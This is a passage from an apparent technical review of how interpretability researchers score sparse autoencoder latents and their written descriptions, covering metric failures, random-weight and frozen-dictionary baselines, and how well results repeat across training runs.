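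To test how much the experiments mattered, Haklay and colleagues mixed the results with randomly shuffled ones before showing them to Claude. Performance barely changed until more than 70% of the mixture was noise, then fell sharply. They conclude that memory alone can't explain the scores. That seems right, but the test doesn't show how much memory helped. Claude may have recovered the pattern from weak evidence, or it may have relied on memory until the results clearly contradicted it.

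### Swapping heads instead of comparing descriptions

Haklay and colleagues also propose a test that needs no expert descriptions. If two heads do the same job, swapping their weights should hardly affect the model. The researchers measure how much the model's predictions change when they swap the weights that determine where the heads attend, and again when they swap the weights that determine what the heads copy. The distance between the heads is the average of the two changes.

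A good grouping should put heads with small distances together. For each head, let $a$ be its average distance to the others in its group and $b$ its average distance to the nearest other group. The *silhouette score* is

$$s=\frac{b-a}{\max(a,b)} .$$

With $a=0.2$ and $b=0.3$, the score is 0.33. A score near 0 means the head fits both groups about equally well, and a negative score means it fits the other group better. Haklay and colleagues report averages for five of the six tasks.

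| Task | Random groups | Experts' groups | Agent, average | One-step system, average |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indirect object, GPT-2 small | −0.28 | 0.21 | 0.03 | −0.08 |
| Indirect object, Pythia-160M | −0.24 | 0.10 | 0.07 | 0.00 |
| Acronyms | −0.18 | 0.16 | −0.02 | 0.00 |
| Coloured objects | −0.28 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.02 |
| Objects in boxes | −0.24 | 0.17 | −0.13 | −0.09 |

The experts' groups scored higher than random ones every time, so they reflect something about the models and not only about the people who drew them up. But their scores are low out of a maximum of 1, and the score for coloured objects is almost zero. Either the published groups combine heads that work differently, or swapping heads is a crude measure of function. Two heads can do the same job on differently encoded inputs, and swapping them would break both. Swapping also makes heads that hardly affect the output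 seem interchangeable whatever they do, and some heads in the indirect-object circuit account for only about 1% of the effect.

Groupings with higher silhouette scores also tended to agree better with the experts, except for Pythia, where the correlation was near zero. This makes the score useful for choosing among repeated runs of an agent, which varied a good deal. But the score measures only the grouping, so it doesn't change if an agent correctly groups the three name movers and then describes their role wrongly.

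### Where the answer key stops

A traced mechanism supports predictions that a label alone cannot. Since the circuit works by detecting the repeated name, Wang and colleagues expected that repeating both names would confuse it. When they inserted a sentence such as "Mary had a good day" before John gives her the drink, GPT-2 small preferred the wrong name 23% of the time, compared with 0.7% without the insertion. The rate was 0.4% when the inserted sentence repeated "John" instead, so the extra sentence alone probably does not explain the increase. They acknowledge that someone could have found these examples without the circuit.

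The same experiment also produced a result they couldn't explain. In the altered sentences, the S-inhibition heads also attended to the second "Mary", which never happens in the original templates and which the published account doesn't cover. The roles in the answer key therefore describe what heads do in one family of sentences. A metric or an agent that detects more general behaviour may be correct even when its results differ from the answer key.

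Researchers also chose whole heads as the unit of explanation. Wu and colleagues tried to change the order of the names through single heads in layer 8 and flipped no answers. Heads 8.6 and 8.10 were the most important, consistent with the circuit, but patching both together flipped fewer than 20% of answers. The full effect required contributions from across the layer. The published heads are the main contributors to a calculation that is more spread out than the diagram shows.

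The three variables in the hand-built dictionary have better support than the labels in most probing studies, because Makelov and colleagues tested whether changing them changes the model's answers in the right way. None of the other sets of variables they tried worked better. But they accept that a fundamentally different set might fit equally well, and the first Othello probes, which used the labels black and white, also allowed successful interventions. An autoencoder that matches the circuit has recovered variables shown to affect the answer in these sentences. If an autoencoder divides the task differently, researchers can use the circuit to show that its latents fail to control the name or the order, but not that they correspond to nothing in the model.

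## Scores for written descriptions of features

Most latents in a large dictionary don't belong to any traced circuit or match any existing label. Researchers usually judge such a latent by its explanation score, and they use language models to both write and test the description.

Researchers first run the network on a large body of text and record where each latent fires. They then show a language model, the *explainer*, some of the passages on which a latent fires most strongly and ask it to describe the latent in a sentence or two. Finally, another model, the *scorer*, uses the description to predict where the latent fires in a set of test passages.

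### From simulation to yes-or-no questions

Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) developed the method at OpenAI, in *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, and applied it to single neurons. GPT-4 described every neuron in GPT-2 and scored each description, and OpenAI published the descriptions and scores. In the scoring method, called *simulation*, GPT-4 uses the description to predict how strongly the neuron activates on each token. The score is the correlation between the predicted and actual activations.

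According to OpenAI's announcement, which AI Singapore reposted in 2024, the vast majority of GPT-4's descriptions scored poorly, and people still wrote better ones. High scores didn't guarantee accuracy either. In *Rigorously Assessing Natural Language Explanations of Neurons*, Huang, Geiger and colleagues (2023) tested whether neurons in GPT-2 XL fired on all the texts that fitted their descriptions and on no others. Even the most confident descriptions had high error rates, and when the researchers intervened on the neurons, they found little or no causal effect related to the described concept.

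Simulation also takes a lot of compute and needs a capable scorer, as Paulo and Belrose (2026) point out in *Evaluating SAE Interpretability Without Explanations*. In 2024, Paulo and colleagues at EleutherAI, a non-profit research group, introduced two scores that take less compute, detection and fuzzing, in which the scorer answers only yes-or-no questions. *FADE* by Puri, Jain and colleagues (2025) introduced purity.

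| Score | What the scorer does | How researchers compute the score |
|---|---|---|
| Simulation | predicts the latent's strength at each token | correlation with the actual strengths |
| Detection | decides whether the latent fires anywhere in a passage | AUROC (0.5 is chance) |
| Fuzzing | decides whether the marked tokens in a passage are ones on which the latent fires | AUROC |
| Purity | rates how clearly each passage expresses the described concept | average precision, which is high if the passages with the strongest firing express the concept |

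### Rare latents and balanced tests

A description can be too broad or too narrow. EleutherAI gives the example of a latent that fires on "stop" after "don't" or "won't". If the description is just "the word 'stop'", it predicts every firing (high recall), but many of the firings it predicts don't occur (low precision). If it mentions only "stop" after "don't", the firings it predicts do occur (high precision), but it misses those after "won't" (low recall). Precision and recall here measure how well the description predicts the latent's firing, whereas in the first-letter experiments they measured how well the latent predicts the letter.

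Detection and fuzzing can hide low precision, because researchers usually test about as many firing examples as silent ones. Suppose a latent fires on 1 token in 1,000, and its description leads to the right prediction on 90% of the firing tokens and 90% of the silent ones. In a million tokens, this gives:

| | Latent fires | Latent is silent |
|---|---|---|
| Description predicts firing | 900 | 99,900 |
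| Description predicts silence | 100 | 899,100 |

*Balanced accuracy*, the average of the two success rates, is 90%. But the description picks out 100,800 tokens, and the latent fires on only 900 of them, less than 1%. In a test with ten firing and ten silent tokens, the same description would typically pick out nine firing tokens and one silent one, so 90% of its picks would be correct. Correlation also depends heavily on the choice of examples. For these yes-or-no predictions, it is 0.8 on the balanced test and 0.08 on the full text.

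A firing rate of 1 in 1,000 is not extreme. In one autoencoder trained for *Building Fast, Evaluating Slow* (van der Ben, Roch et al., 2026), the average latent fires on about 0.24% of tokens. At that rate, when the description predicts that the latent fires, it would be right about 2% of the time. Precision is higher for whole passages. A latent that fires on 1 token in 1,000 fires in at most 3.2% of 32-token passages, so a description that is right on 90% of the passages where the latent fires and 90% of the rest has a precision of up to 23%.

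Balancing the test makes sense because 1,000 random tokens would contain only about one firing. Researchers could correct for the imbalance afterwards by weighting the two error rates by how often the latent fires, but they would need to know the false alarm rate very precisely. At least half of the example description's picks would be correct only if it raised a false alarm on no more than about 1 in 1,100 silent tokens. Ten silent examples can't distinguish that rate from 5%, because a description with a 5% rate would produce no false alarms in 60% of such tests.

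*Beyond Token Scale* (2026) still uses balanced scoring. It tests each description on four active and four inactive passages and takes the harmonic mean of the two success rates. A description that is right on 90% of each kind would average about 0.89, however rare the latent. *From Input to Output* (2026) instead uses harder negative examples, which are prompts that a language model writes to be close in meaning to the description but that should not activate the latent. For the "stop" latent, these might include sentences about bus stops. Such prompts are more likely to expose a description that is too broad, but testing on them still doesn't measure how often false alarms occur in ordinary text.

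### Altering the labels on purpose

In *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025) tested the formulas behind such scores. They observed that nearly all the formulas compare how strongly a neuron responds to each input with whether the described concept is present in that input. They illustrated the choice of formula with six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a neuron that fires only on pets.

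| Description | Recall | Precision | Overlap (IoU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| dog | 0.67 | 1 | 0.67 |
| cat | 0.33 | 1 | 0.33 |
| pet | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| animal | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |

IoU, or intersection over union, is the number of inputs where the neuron fires and the concept is present, divided by the number where at least one of these holds. For a neuron that fires exactly when a pet is present, the descriptions "pet" and "animal" get the same recall, and "pet" and "dog" get the same precision. A common way to check descriptions is to show people the inputs on which a neuron fires most strongly and ask whether the description fits. Oikarinen and colleagues show that this measures only recall.

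They then tested 18 metrics on neurons whose concepts they had labels for. In the *missing labels test*, they deleted a random half of the concept's labels, which makes the concept too narrow. In the *extra labels test*, they doubled the number of labels by adding random ones, which makes it too broad. A reliable metric should give a lower score in both cases. A metric passed if its score dropped by more than 0.001, on a scale from 0 to 1, for more than 90% of neurons. They ran both tests on real neurons from vision and language models and on simulated neurons that matched a concept perfectly.

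The table gives some of the results for real neurons. The last column comes from another experiment, in which each metric scored correct and incorrect descriptions of neurons whose function was known, such as those in a classifier's final layer. This column shows how well each metric ranked the correct descriptions above the incorrect ones, where 1 is a perfect ranking.

| Metric | Score dropped, missing labels | Score dropped, extra labels | Ranking of correct descriptions |
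|---|---|---|---|
| Recall | 99% | 0% | 0.67 |
| Precision | 46% | 100% | 0.80 |
| Accuracy | 24% | 70% | 0.72 |
| Balanced accuracy | 99% | 54% | 0.80 |
| AUROC | 95% | 59% | 0.77 |
| Correlation, top-and-random sample | 88% | 60% | 0.66 |
| Correlation, all inputs | 99% | 100% | 0.88 |
| F1 | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| IoU | 94% | 100% | 0.81 |
| AUPRC | 96% | 99% | 0.84 |

Only cosine similarity and the last four metrics in the table passed, and two others were borderline. A drawback of cosine similarity is that it is very sensitive to a neuron's average activation. AUPRC, the area under the precision-recall curve, summarises precision at every possible threshold.

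Most failures occur when the concept is rare. If a neuron fires on 1 input in 1,000 and a concept matches it perfectly, doubling the number of positive labels wrongly labels about 1 in 1,000 of the inputs on which the neuron is silent. Precision then falls from 1 to 0.5, F1 to 0.67 and correlation to 0.71. Balanced accuracy falls only to 0.9995, a drop of 0.0005, which is below the threshold of 0.001 and too small to detect above the noise in any real experiment. When the simulated neurons fired on more than 10% of inputs, every metric except recall passed the extra labels test.

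The method that Bills and colleagues used also fails. They computed correlation on a *top-and-random* sample, in which half the inputs were those with the strongest activations and half were random. In the example above, 25 random inputs have about a 1 in 40 chance of including any of the added labels, so the score would usually stay the same. Oikarinen and colleagues think this explains why Huang, Geiger and colleagues found so many errors in descriptions with high simulation scores. Detection and fuzzing have a similar weakness. When a scorer answers only yes or no, the AUROC equals balanced accuracy.

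A metric that fails a label test can still be useful. Balanced accuracy ranked the correct descriptions of known neurons almost as well as F1 did, probably because most of the wrong descriptions were about something else rather than slightly too broad. The failure matters more for a new latent, because the plausible descriptions are often broader and narrower versions of the same idea.

Researchers need labels to run these tests on real neurons, but the results largely apply to new latents too, because they follow from how the metric is calculated and how often a neuron fires. Researchers can measure the firing rate of any latent.

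The labels are harder to replace. For a new latent they come from the scorer, whose mistakes can outnumber the true examples of a rare concept. In *C$^{2}$R* (2026), a study of a new way to train autoencoders, GPT-5-mini matched human judgements 97.3% of the time. If it also mislabelled 2.7% of the tokens where a latent is silent, a latent that fires on 1 token in 1,000 would have about 27 false alarms for every true firing, and even a perfect description would receive a very low F1.

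### How much the pipeline affects the score

Van der Ben and colleagues left aside what the scores mean and asked whether they are repeatable. They tested simulation, detection, fuzzing and purity on autoencoders for two language models, the small Pythia-160M and the larger Apertus-8B. With Gemini Flash as the scorer throughout, they changed one part of the pipeline at a time for up to about 250 latents per model:

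- *Text collection.* The passages came from the Pile (the mixed collection on which the autoencoders were trained), another web collection called C4, Wikipedia or computer code.
- *Draw.* The explainer saw a random ten of the 100 passages with the strongest activations, and the researchers repeated this five times.
- *Explainer.* Either Gemini Flash or GPT-4o-mini wrote the description.
- *Wording.* Gemini Flash paraphrased each description three times.

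They also compared three autoencoder designs (standard, BatchTopK and Matryoshka) with everything else fixed, and estimated how much of the variance in scores came from each source. The table gives percentages for Pythia and then for Apertus.

| Source of variation | Simulation | Detection | Fuzzing | Purity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Text collection | 38 / 39 | 60 / 46 | 48 / 29 | 24 / 23 |
| Draw | 50 / 47 | 20 / 17 | 11 / 8 | 63 / 62 |
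| Explainer | 5 / 5 | 11 / 9 | 11 / 6 | 7 / 9 |
| Wording | 4 / 5 | 8 / 13 | 29 / 57 | 7 / 5 |
| Autoencoder design | 2 / 3 | 1 / 15 | 0 / 0 | 0 / 1 |

These figures are from the paper's appendix. The main text gives different values for some of them, such as 59% instead of 50% for the draw in simulation on Pythia. The percentages add up to about 100 without counting differences between latents, although the statistical model includes them. They therefore show how the other variation divides up, but not how large it is compared with real differences between latents.

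For that, van der Ben and colleagues used the *intraclass correlation* (ICC):

$$\text{ICC}=\frac{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{between latents}}+\sigma^2_{\text{within a latent}}} .$$

If the variance between latents is 0.03 and repeated scores for the same latent have a variance of 0.01, the intraclass correlation (ICC) is 0.75, which is good by the study's standard; an ICC below 0.5 is poor. Simulation and detection scores changed little when a description was paraphrased (ICCs of 0.82 to 0.93), but fuzzing scores had ICCs of only 0.24 and 0.27. With a new draw or a new text collection, all four scores had poor ICCs on both models, and the ICCs for simulation and purity across draws were slightly below zero.

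Changing the text collection tests more than noise, because a latent for programming terms should behave differently on Wikipedia and on code. However, van der Ben and colleagues also found poor agreement between the Pile and C4, which are much more alike.

The result for draws is harder to interpret. On Pythia, the average simulation score was 0.52 in one draw and −0.12 in another. Random choices made separately for each latent should almost cancel out over about 240 latents, leaving a standard error of about 0.02, so something probably changed for all latents at once. That would inflate the draw's share of the variance. Also, the paper describes predictions for each token, but the published simulation prompt calls for one number per text, so the finding may not apply to simulation as Bills and colleagues designed it.

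The rankings of latents were also unstable, which a shift common to all latents would not explain. For simulation, detection and purity, the ten best latents in one draw overlapped with the ten best in another about as much as two random lists would.

Small tests probably account for part of this. Detection used ten firing and ten silent passages per latent. If a description is right on 90% of each kind, chance alone gives its score a standard deviation of about 0.07, while scores for different Pythia latents on the Pile had a standard deviation of only 0.086. More test passages would reduce this noise. Errors for individual latents mostly cancel out in an average, which explains how Chanin could find the explanation score of a whole autoencoder to be among the steadiest benchmarks. The average detection score in van der Ben's five draws also stayed between 0.61 and 0.63. An average score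 can therefore be steady enough to compare dictionaries even when scores for single latents are too noisy to rely on.

Comparing the descriptions did not reveal how much the simulation score varied. For one latent, the explainer wrote nearly the same description in all five draws, but the simulation score ranged from −0.18 to 0.73. The detection score was 0.65 in every draw.

Van der Ben and colleagues propose a *stability check* that works on any set of latents because it needs no labels. Researchers repeat the scoring with several draws and calculate the ICC, which should be at least 0.5. They also compare the lists of top latents from different draws, which should overlap at least twice as much as random lists. This overlap threshold is very lenient. Two random lists of ten from 250 latents share 0.4 latents on average, and two lists that share a single latent already overlap about 2.6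 times as much as expected. Researchers who want to select individual latents should require far more agreement.

### A bad description or a bad latent

A low score can mean that the description is wrong or that the latent responds to no single thing that anyone could describe. Puri and colleagues designed the four measures in FADE to help tell these apart:

- *Clarity.* A language model writes new texts from the description. The score is high if they activate the latent more strongly than random passages do.
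- *Responsiveness.* The model rates natural passages by whether they express the concept. The score is high if those that do activate the latent more strongly than those that don't.
- *Purity.* This uses the same ratings to check whether the strongest activations are limited to the concept.
- *Faithfulness.* Researchers amplify or reverse the latent while the network writes, and measure how much more often the concept appears in the output.

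For clarity and responsiveness, the score is $|2\,\text{AUROC}-1|$, so 0 means no separation and 1 means complete separation. If $R_0$ is the share of outputs that contain the concept when the latent is at zero, and $R_{\max}$ the highest share under any setting, then

$$\text{faithfulness}=\frac{\max(R_{\max}-R_0,\,0)}{1-R_0} .$$

The pattern of scores can help explain a low score. One latent fires on the expression "under someone's belt", but its description was just "belt". Its responsiveness and purity were high because the natural passages that activated it contained the word "belt". Clarity was low, presumably because the new texts were about belts that people wear. The latent is fine, but the description is too vague. For another latent, the description captured the main concept but purity was low, and Puri and colleagues conclude that the latent also responds to unrelated things.

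Low purity alone is weak evidence against a latent. Puri and colleagues accept that a latent may represent several topics as long as the description names them all, so a better description might raise the score. They tested this on a Gemma Scope autoencoder with about 16,000 latents by comparing descriptions from Neuronpedia (a public library of latents) with their own. With their descriptions, average clarity rose from 0.43 to 0.57, responsiveness from 0.67 to 0.78 and purity from 0.60 to 0.69. The improvement must come from the descriptions, because the autoencoder was the same. The choice of explainer made an even larger difference, with average purity at 0.35 for descriptions from Llama-3.2-1B, a very small model, and 0.73 for those from GPT-4o. Only scores that stay low after several good attempts at a description suggest a problem with the latent, and even then a suitable description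 may exist that no explainer found.

Puri and colleagues also compared FADE with simulation, using published descriptions of neurons in Llama-3.1-8B. The 10% of descriptions with the highest simulation scores were only slightly better than average on clarity and responsiveness, and they were worse on purity, which means their neurons were more likely to respond to things other than those described.

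The average faithfulness was about 0.17 for latents and 0.01 for ordinary neurons. If 10% of outputs already contain a concept, a score of 0.17 means the best setting raises that share to only about 25%. The score can miss latents that suppress a concept, and it doesn't reflect whether the altered text still makes sense.

### Why experts scored below the pipeline

In a 2026 comparison, Parkhamchuk and Payne examined descriptions from Delphi, EleutherAI's software for writing and scoring them. They first reviewed the descriptions of 50 latents from a Gemma Scope autoencoder by hand and judged 19 (38%) inadequate. Seven were too broad or too narrow, and seven described the input when the latent was better explained by the next word it promotes. Two were factually wrong, including "short substrings" for a latent that fires on tokens ending in "u". The other three were unclear or too long.

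They then built an agent on Claude Haiku 4.5 that could test hypotheses, for example by writing sentences that should not activate a latent. They also asked human interpretability researchers to describe latents with Neuronpedia's full set of tools. They scored all three sets of descriptions with Delphi, using Claude Haiku 4.5 as the scorer.

| Source of description (27 latents) | Detection | Fuzzing | Embedding |
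|---|---|---|---|
| Human experts | 58.0% | 58.9% | 85.9% |
| Agent | 80.9% | 76.5% | 87.5% |
| Delphi | 85.1% | 78.8% | 87.5% |

The experts had the best score for only one latent. One of their descriptions covered "so" and "thus" in "so far" and "thus far", and "to" in "to date". It scored 59% on detection, while Delphi's description, "The phrase 'so far'", scored 97.5%. The experts' description covers every case in Delphi's and a few more, so if it is correct, a scorer that applied it properly should do about as well. Parkhamchuk and Payne suggest that the scorer misapplies descriptions that contain qualifications. The embedding scores support this, because the experts came close to Delphi on them. A small model produces those scores by comparing descriptions with passages by similarity of meaning, so no scorer has to apply a rule.

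The scores also penalised information about what a latent does. The experts described one latent as anticipating a word related to applications, and their description scored 55%. Delphi's description, which covered the preceding text, scored 85.5%. Detection and fuzzing test only where a latent fires, so a correct account of its effect on the output can't raise the score and may lower it. The agent had a tool for finding such effects but rarely used it, which Parkhamchuk and Payne attributed to the scoring. For another latent, the agent tried 45 rewordings of its description without investigating further, and gained two percentage points. A simple script that tried several styles of description and kept the highest-scoring one outscored both Delphi and the agent.

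Parkhamchuk and Payne take the results as weak evidence that the quality of the latents limits the scores, since even the best description did worse on latents that fired on many different tokens. Latent quality can't explain the gap between the experts and Delphi, because both described the same latents. The gap must come from the descriptions or from how the scorer used them. The experts' descriptions may also be less accurate than Parkhamchuk and Payne believe. The experts wrote them to meet the same five criteria that Parkhamchuk and Payne use to call them better, and nobody had an independent account of what the latents represent. The comparison covered 27 latents, one autoencoder layer and one scorer. It shows that short rules that are easy to apply score higher, but not that experts generally write better descriptions.

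### Judging a latent without describing it

Paulo and Belrose's *intruder detection* test doesn't use a description, so its scores don't depend on wording. An evaluator sees four passages that activate a latent and one that doesn't, with tokens marked in each, and has to pick the one that doesn't. Guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves on 105 latents from a small language model. They averaged 64% overall and 78% on passages with the strongest activations, and scored below 30% on about one latent in seven. Claude Sonnet 3.5 scored high and low on largely the same latents, with a rank correlation of 0.83 between its scores and theirs.

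Among the older scores, fuzzing had a correlation of 0.77 with human accuracy on the same latents, compared with 0.48 for detection. Van der Ben and colleagues had found the reverse order for repeatability, with detection the most stable and fuzzing unreliable. The two studies used different models and versions of the scores, but repeatability is clearly not enough to show that a score measures how well people can recognise a latent's pattern.

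Intruder detection, the scoring pipeline, FADE and the stability check work on any new latent, because they need only recorded activations and a language model. The label tests on real neurons and the ranking of correct descriptions require known concepts. The tests that work without known concepts give weaker results. In intruder detection, for example, the odd passage is usually unrelated to the others, so an evaluator who noticed only the word "stop" would do well on the latent that fires on "stop" after "don't", and the test would not show that the evaluator had missed the "don't". The test also would not show which passages the latent should fire on but doesn't, or whether the pattern depends on anything the network learned, since latents from networks with random weights can also receive high scores.

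## Random baselines and repeated training

A score of 0.9 for a latent's description means little unless we know what score the same procedure gives when there is nothing to find. A new latent has no known correct description to compare against, but researchers can run the procedure on a network or dictionary that they know has learned little or nothing.

### Autoencoders for untrained networks

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, trained TopK autoencoders on Pythia language models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters. They compared five versions of each model:

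- *Trained.* This is the ordinary model.
- *Initial.* This version has the weights from before the first training step.
- *Re-randomised, with embeddings.* The researchers replaced all weights with random values that had the same mean and variance as the trained ones.
- *Re-randomised, without embeddings.* They did the same but kept the trained embeddings (the vectors that represent each token at the start) and the matching output weights.
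- *Noise control.* The model is the trained one, but it receives a fresh random vector every time a token occurs, so no word has a fixed vector.

Llama 3.1 70B wrote descriptions of 100 sampled latents from each autoencoder and tested them, mainly by fuzzing. In the largest model, scores for the trained network and the three random ones overlapped, while the noise control scored close to chance. The trained and random networks were also usually closer to each other in explained variance than to the control.

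The noise control contains a fully trained network, yet it did much worse than untrained networks. The explanation score depended most on whether each token had a consistent vector, not on whether the network had been trained.

The gap between trained and random networks was larger in small models. Random versions of the 70-million-parameter model had relatively low explanation scores, and Bricken and colleagues had earlier found that such scores clearly distinguished trained from random one-layer transformers. Heap and colleagues also cite work on chess in which autoencoders extracted much more meaningful structure from trained networks than from random ones. They suggest that language is different because each concept occurs rarely in text, so text has a sparse structure even before a network processes it.

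Loss recovered could not serve as a comparison, because a random network predicts the next word very badly with or without the reconstruction. The measure that did separate the networks was the entropy of the tokens on which a latent fires,

$$H=-\sum_t p_t\log_2 p_t ,$$

where $p_t$ is the share of the latent's total activation that falls on token $t$ in its strongest passages. A latent that fires only on "Fest" has an entropy of 0. One that fires equally on eight different tokens has an entropy of 3 bits.

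Average entropy rose from layer to layer in trained networks, but in random networks it was generally lower and did not rise in this way. Typical latents from random networks fired on single tokens such as "trainers", "papers" or "small". One fired on "Stark" in "Starkville", "Stark Raving Solutions" and "Tony Stark", and it was automatically described as a latent for nouns about people or entities with authority over something. Trained networks also had single-token latents, but some of their latents fired on many different tokens and still received high explanation scores. In random networks, latents with higher entropy tended to score worse.

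Entropy is only a rough guide to how abstract a latent is, as Heap and colleagues acknowledge. A latent for punctuation could have high entropy without representing anything abstract, and the noise control had the highest entropy. Random networks seem unable to produce latents that have both high entropy and a good description.

The explanation score was also insensitive to the quality of the dictionary. For a model with a billion parameters, the researchers tried autoencoders with only twice as many latents as activation entries and four active latents per token. These reconstructed the activations much worse than the standard autoencoders did, but had similar explanation scores.

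### How structure in text survives random weights

Random weights do not scramble their input as thoroughly as one might expect. Suppose that an activation is a sum of a few feature directions, $x=Dz$, where the columns of $D$ are the directions and $z$ contains the strengths, most of them zero. A layer that multiplies this by a random matrix $W$ gives

$$Wx=(WD)\,z .$$

Multiplying by $W$ changes the directions from $D$ to $WD$ but leaves the strengths $z$ the same, so an input with only three features present still has only three afterward. An autoencoder trained on the output can therefore find features that come from the text and the token vectors, even if the layer has learned nothing.

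Real layers also contain nonlinear steps, so Heap and colleagues passed artificial data through small random networks with a ReLU. Before the data passed through a network, autoencoders needed far fewer active latents to represent data built from sparse features than to represent unstructured noise. Afterwards the difference was much smaller, mostly because the noise had become easier to represent sparsely. Random layers may therefore add apparent structure as well as preserve it. The researchers leave open which effect matters more in their language models.

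A latent for "Fest" in a random network may be accurate, since the activations do contain the token's identity. Heap and colleagues accept that the autoencoder may be correctly describing a simple computation. But because such a latent can appear in an untrained network, finding one in a trained network is very weak evidence about what the network has learned.

### Dictionaries with random parts

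Korznikov and colleagues kept the language model intact and randomised part of the autoencoder instead. Besides their tests on synthetic data, they trained autoencoders on two layers of Gemma-2-2B and one layer of Llama-3-8B, with three restricted versions for comparison:

- In the *frozen decoder*, the latents' directions are random and never change. The encoder can still learn when each latent should fire.
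- In the *frozen encoder*, the directions used to decide when a latent fires are random and fixed. Training can adjust only the thresholds and the decoder.
- In the *soft-frozen decoder*, each latent's direction may move during training but must keep a cosine of at least 0.8 with its random starting direction.

The paper's introduction reports that these baselines match fully trained autoencoders on explained variance (0.79 against 0.85), explanation score (0.87 against 0.90), probing (0.69 against 0.72) and causal editing with RAVEL (0.73 against 0.72). No single baseline achieved all four figures. The explained variance and editing figures come from the soft-frozen decoder, and the probing figure comes from the frozen decoder. The body of the paper gives the soft-frozen decoder an explanation score of 0.88, from a single run. The other results for BatchTopK on layer 12 of Gemma, averaged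 over three seeds, were as follows.

| Version | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Probing, five latents | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.849 | 0.720 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.723 | 0.728 |
| Frozen decoder, matched to the data | 0.570 | 0.692 | 0.797 | 0.554 |
| Frozen decoder, uniform | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.768 | 0.562 |
| Frozen encoder, uniform | 0.475 | 0.638 | 0.731 | 0.641 |

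("Uniform" directions are equally likely to point anywhere. "Matched" ones are random too, but more likely to point where real activations vary most, so they contain some information about the data.)

The fully frozen versions reconstruct much less of the variance and are clearly worse at editing. Only the soft-frozen decoder comes close to the trained autoencoder on both, so the argument depends heavily on how random that version is.

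### How much learning a cosine of 0.8 allows

A cosine of 0.8 corresponds to an angle of about 37 degrees. If a latent starts in the random direction $r$ and moves as far as the rule permits, its new direction is

$$d=0.8\,r+0.6\,u ,$$

where $u$ has length 1 and is at right angles to $r$. Training can choose $u$ freely. In Gemma's 2,304 dimensions, a random direction typically has a cosine of only about 0.02 with any given feature. The start $r$ is thus almost at right angles to the feature, which leaves training free to point $u$ almost straight at it. The latent's cosine with the feature then rises from about 0.02 to about 0.6, roughly 29 times the typical value for a random direction.

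Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the chance of an arbitrary feature lying within a cosine of 0.8 of any of the 73,728 random starts is below $10^{-315}$. They conclude that the soft-frozen decoder works by combining nearly random directions through "vanishingly small adjustments". The calculation shows that no latent can point exactly along a typical feature. A latent also cannot reach a cosine of 0.8 with the feature, the threshold for recovery in their synthetic tests, because its start would need a cosine of at least 0.28 with the feature and the closest of the 73,728 starts has only about 0.09. But the calculation does not rule out a cosine of 0.6, which is far from random. When such a latent fires, a large part of its contribution can point along the feature, while the random remainder may have little effect on the behaviour being edited. This could explain why editing worked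 so well.

Their own test of stricter limits supports this reading. With a minimum cosine of 0.95, a direction can move by at most 18 degrees but can still reach a cosine of about 0.31 with a feature, which is 15 times the typical chance value.

| Minimum cosine with the start | Explained variance | Probing, one latent | Editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| No limit | 0.852 | 0.721 | 0.720 |
| 0.80 | 0.785 | 0.659 | 0.728 |
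| 0.90 | 0.734 | 0.639 | 0.712 |
| 0.95 | 0.691 | 0.637 | 0.681 |
| 1 (uniform frozen decoder) | 0.430 | 0.669 | 0.562 |

Going from no limit to a limit of 0.95 lowers explained variance by 0.16 and the editing score by 0.04. Preventing the remaining 18 degrees of movement lowers them by another 0.26 and 0.12. Small changes of angle in a space this large evidently allow a lot of learning.

Korznikov and colleagues also report that explained variance in one JumpReLU autoencoder reached 0.80 after 5% of training, while most directions were still close to where they had started. They call this lazy training and see it as a sign that autoencoders reconstruct well without discovering new directions. However, a direction can stay at a small angle to its starting position and still gain a large component along a real feature.

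### What the frozen dictionaries can show

Across all models and layers, the fully trained autoencoder was significantly better than the fully frozen versions in 39 of 48 comparisons on single-latent probing and editing, but significantly better than the soft-frozen version in only 2 of 12. On explained variance, it was significantly better in all 30 comparisons. Each test used three seeds, so a gap that was not significant may still be real.

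The editing score's scale is also misleading, because an edit that does nothing should score about 0.5. The score averages how well an edit changes the intended fact and how well it leaves other facts alone, and doing nothing should get about 0 on the first and 1 on the second. On Llama, one frozen JumpReLU autoencoder failed completely, with an explained variance of 0.000 and probing at the guessing rate of 0.500. It still scored 0.485 on editing, while the fully trained one scored 0.527. If the baseline is about 0.5, the frozen decoders on layer 12 of Gemma achieved only about a quarter of the trained autoencoder's improvement over it. On the other two layers, even the trained autoencoders scored only 0.51 to 0.53, so the test could hardly distinguish good autoencoders from bad ones there.

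A frozen decoder is a poor baseline for explanation scores and probing because both depend only on when latents fire, as Chanin's experiment with shuffled decoders showed. The encoder is still trained in this baseline, so its latents very likely fire in recognisable patterns. The frozen encoder is a more informative baseline. About 30% of its latents had explanation scores above 0.7, and its best single latent classified concepts with 64% accuracy, compared with 50% for guessing. Random directions can do this because the activations contain the information and the test picks the most suitable of tens of thousands of latents.

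Soft-frozen latents almost certainly do not point along the model's features, if it has such features, yet they score about as well as ordinary latents on explanation and editing. A good score on these metrics is therefore not enough to establish that a particular latent has the right direction. The experiments don't show that random dictionaries are as good as trained ones, or that ordinary autoencoders learn nothing. Korznikov and colleagues describe their results as a criticism of the evaluation methods, not of autoencoders themselves. They recommend training all three baselines alongside any new design and comparing it with them separately on each metric.

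### Training the same autoencoder again

If an autoencoder discovers features that belong to the model, one might expect a second autoencoder to find the same ones. In *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) tested this on an MLP layer of Pythia-160M. They trained two autoencoders with about 33,000 latents each on the same data in the same order, changing only the random seed that sets the initial weights.

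The researchers matched the two dictionaries' latents one to one, once by their encoder directions and once by their decoder directions. They counted a latent as shared if both matchings gave it the same partner with a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The two dictionaries shared only 42% of their latents. When the researchers trained nine autoencoders, about 35% of the latents in each had no match in any of the other eight. Two autoencoders trained on Llama 3 8B, each with about 131,000 latents, shared 30%.

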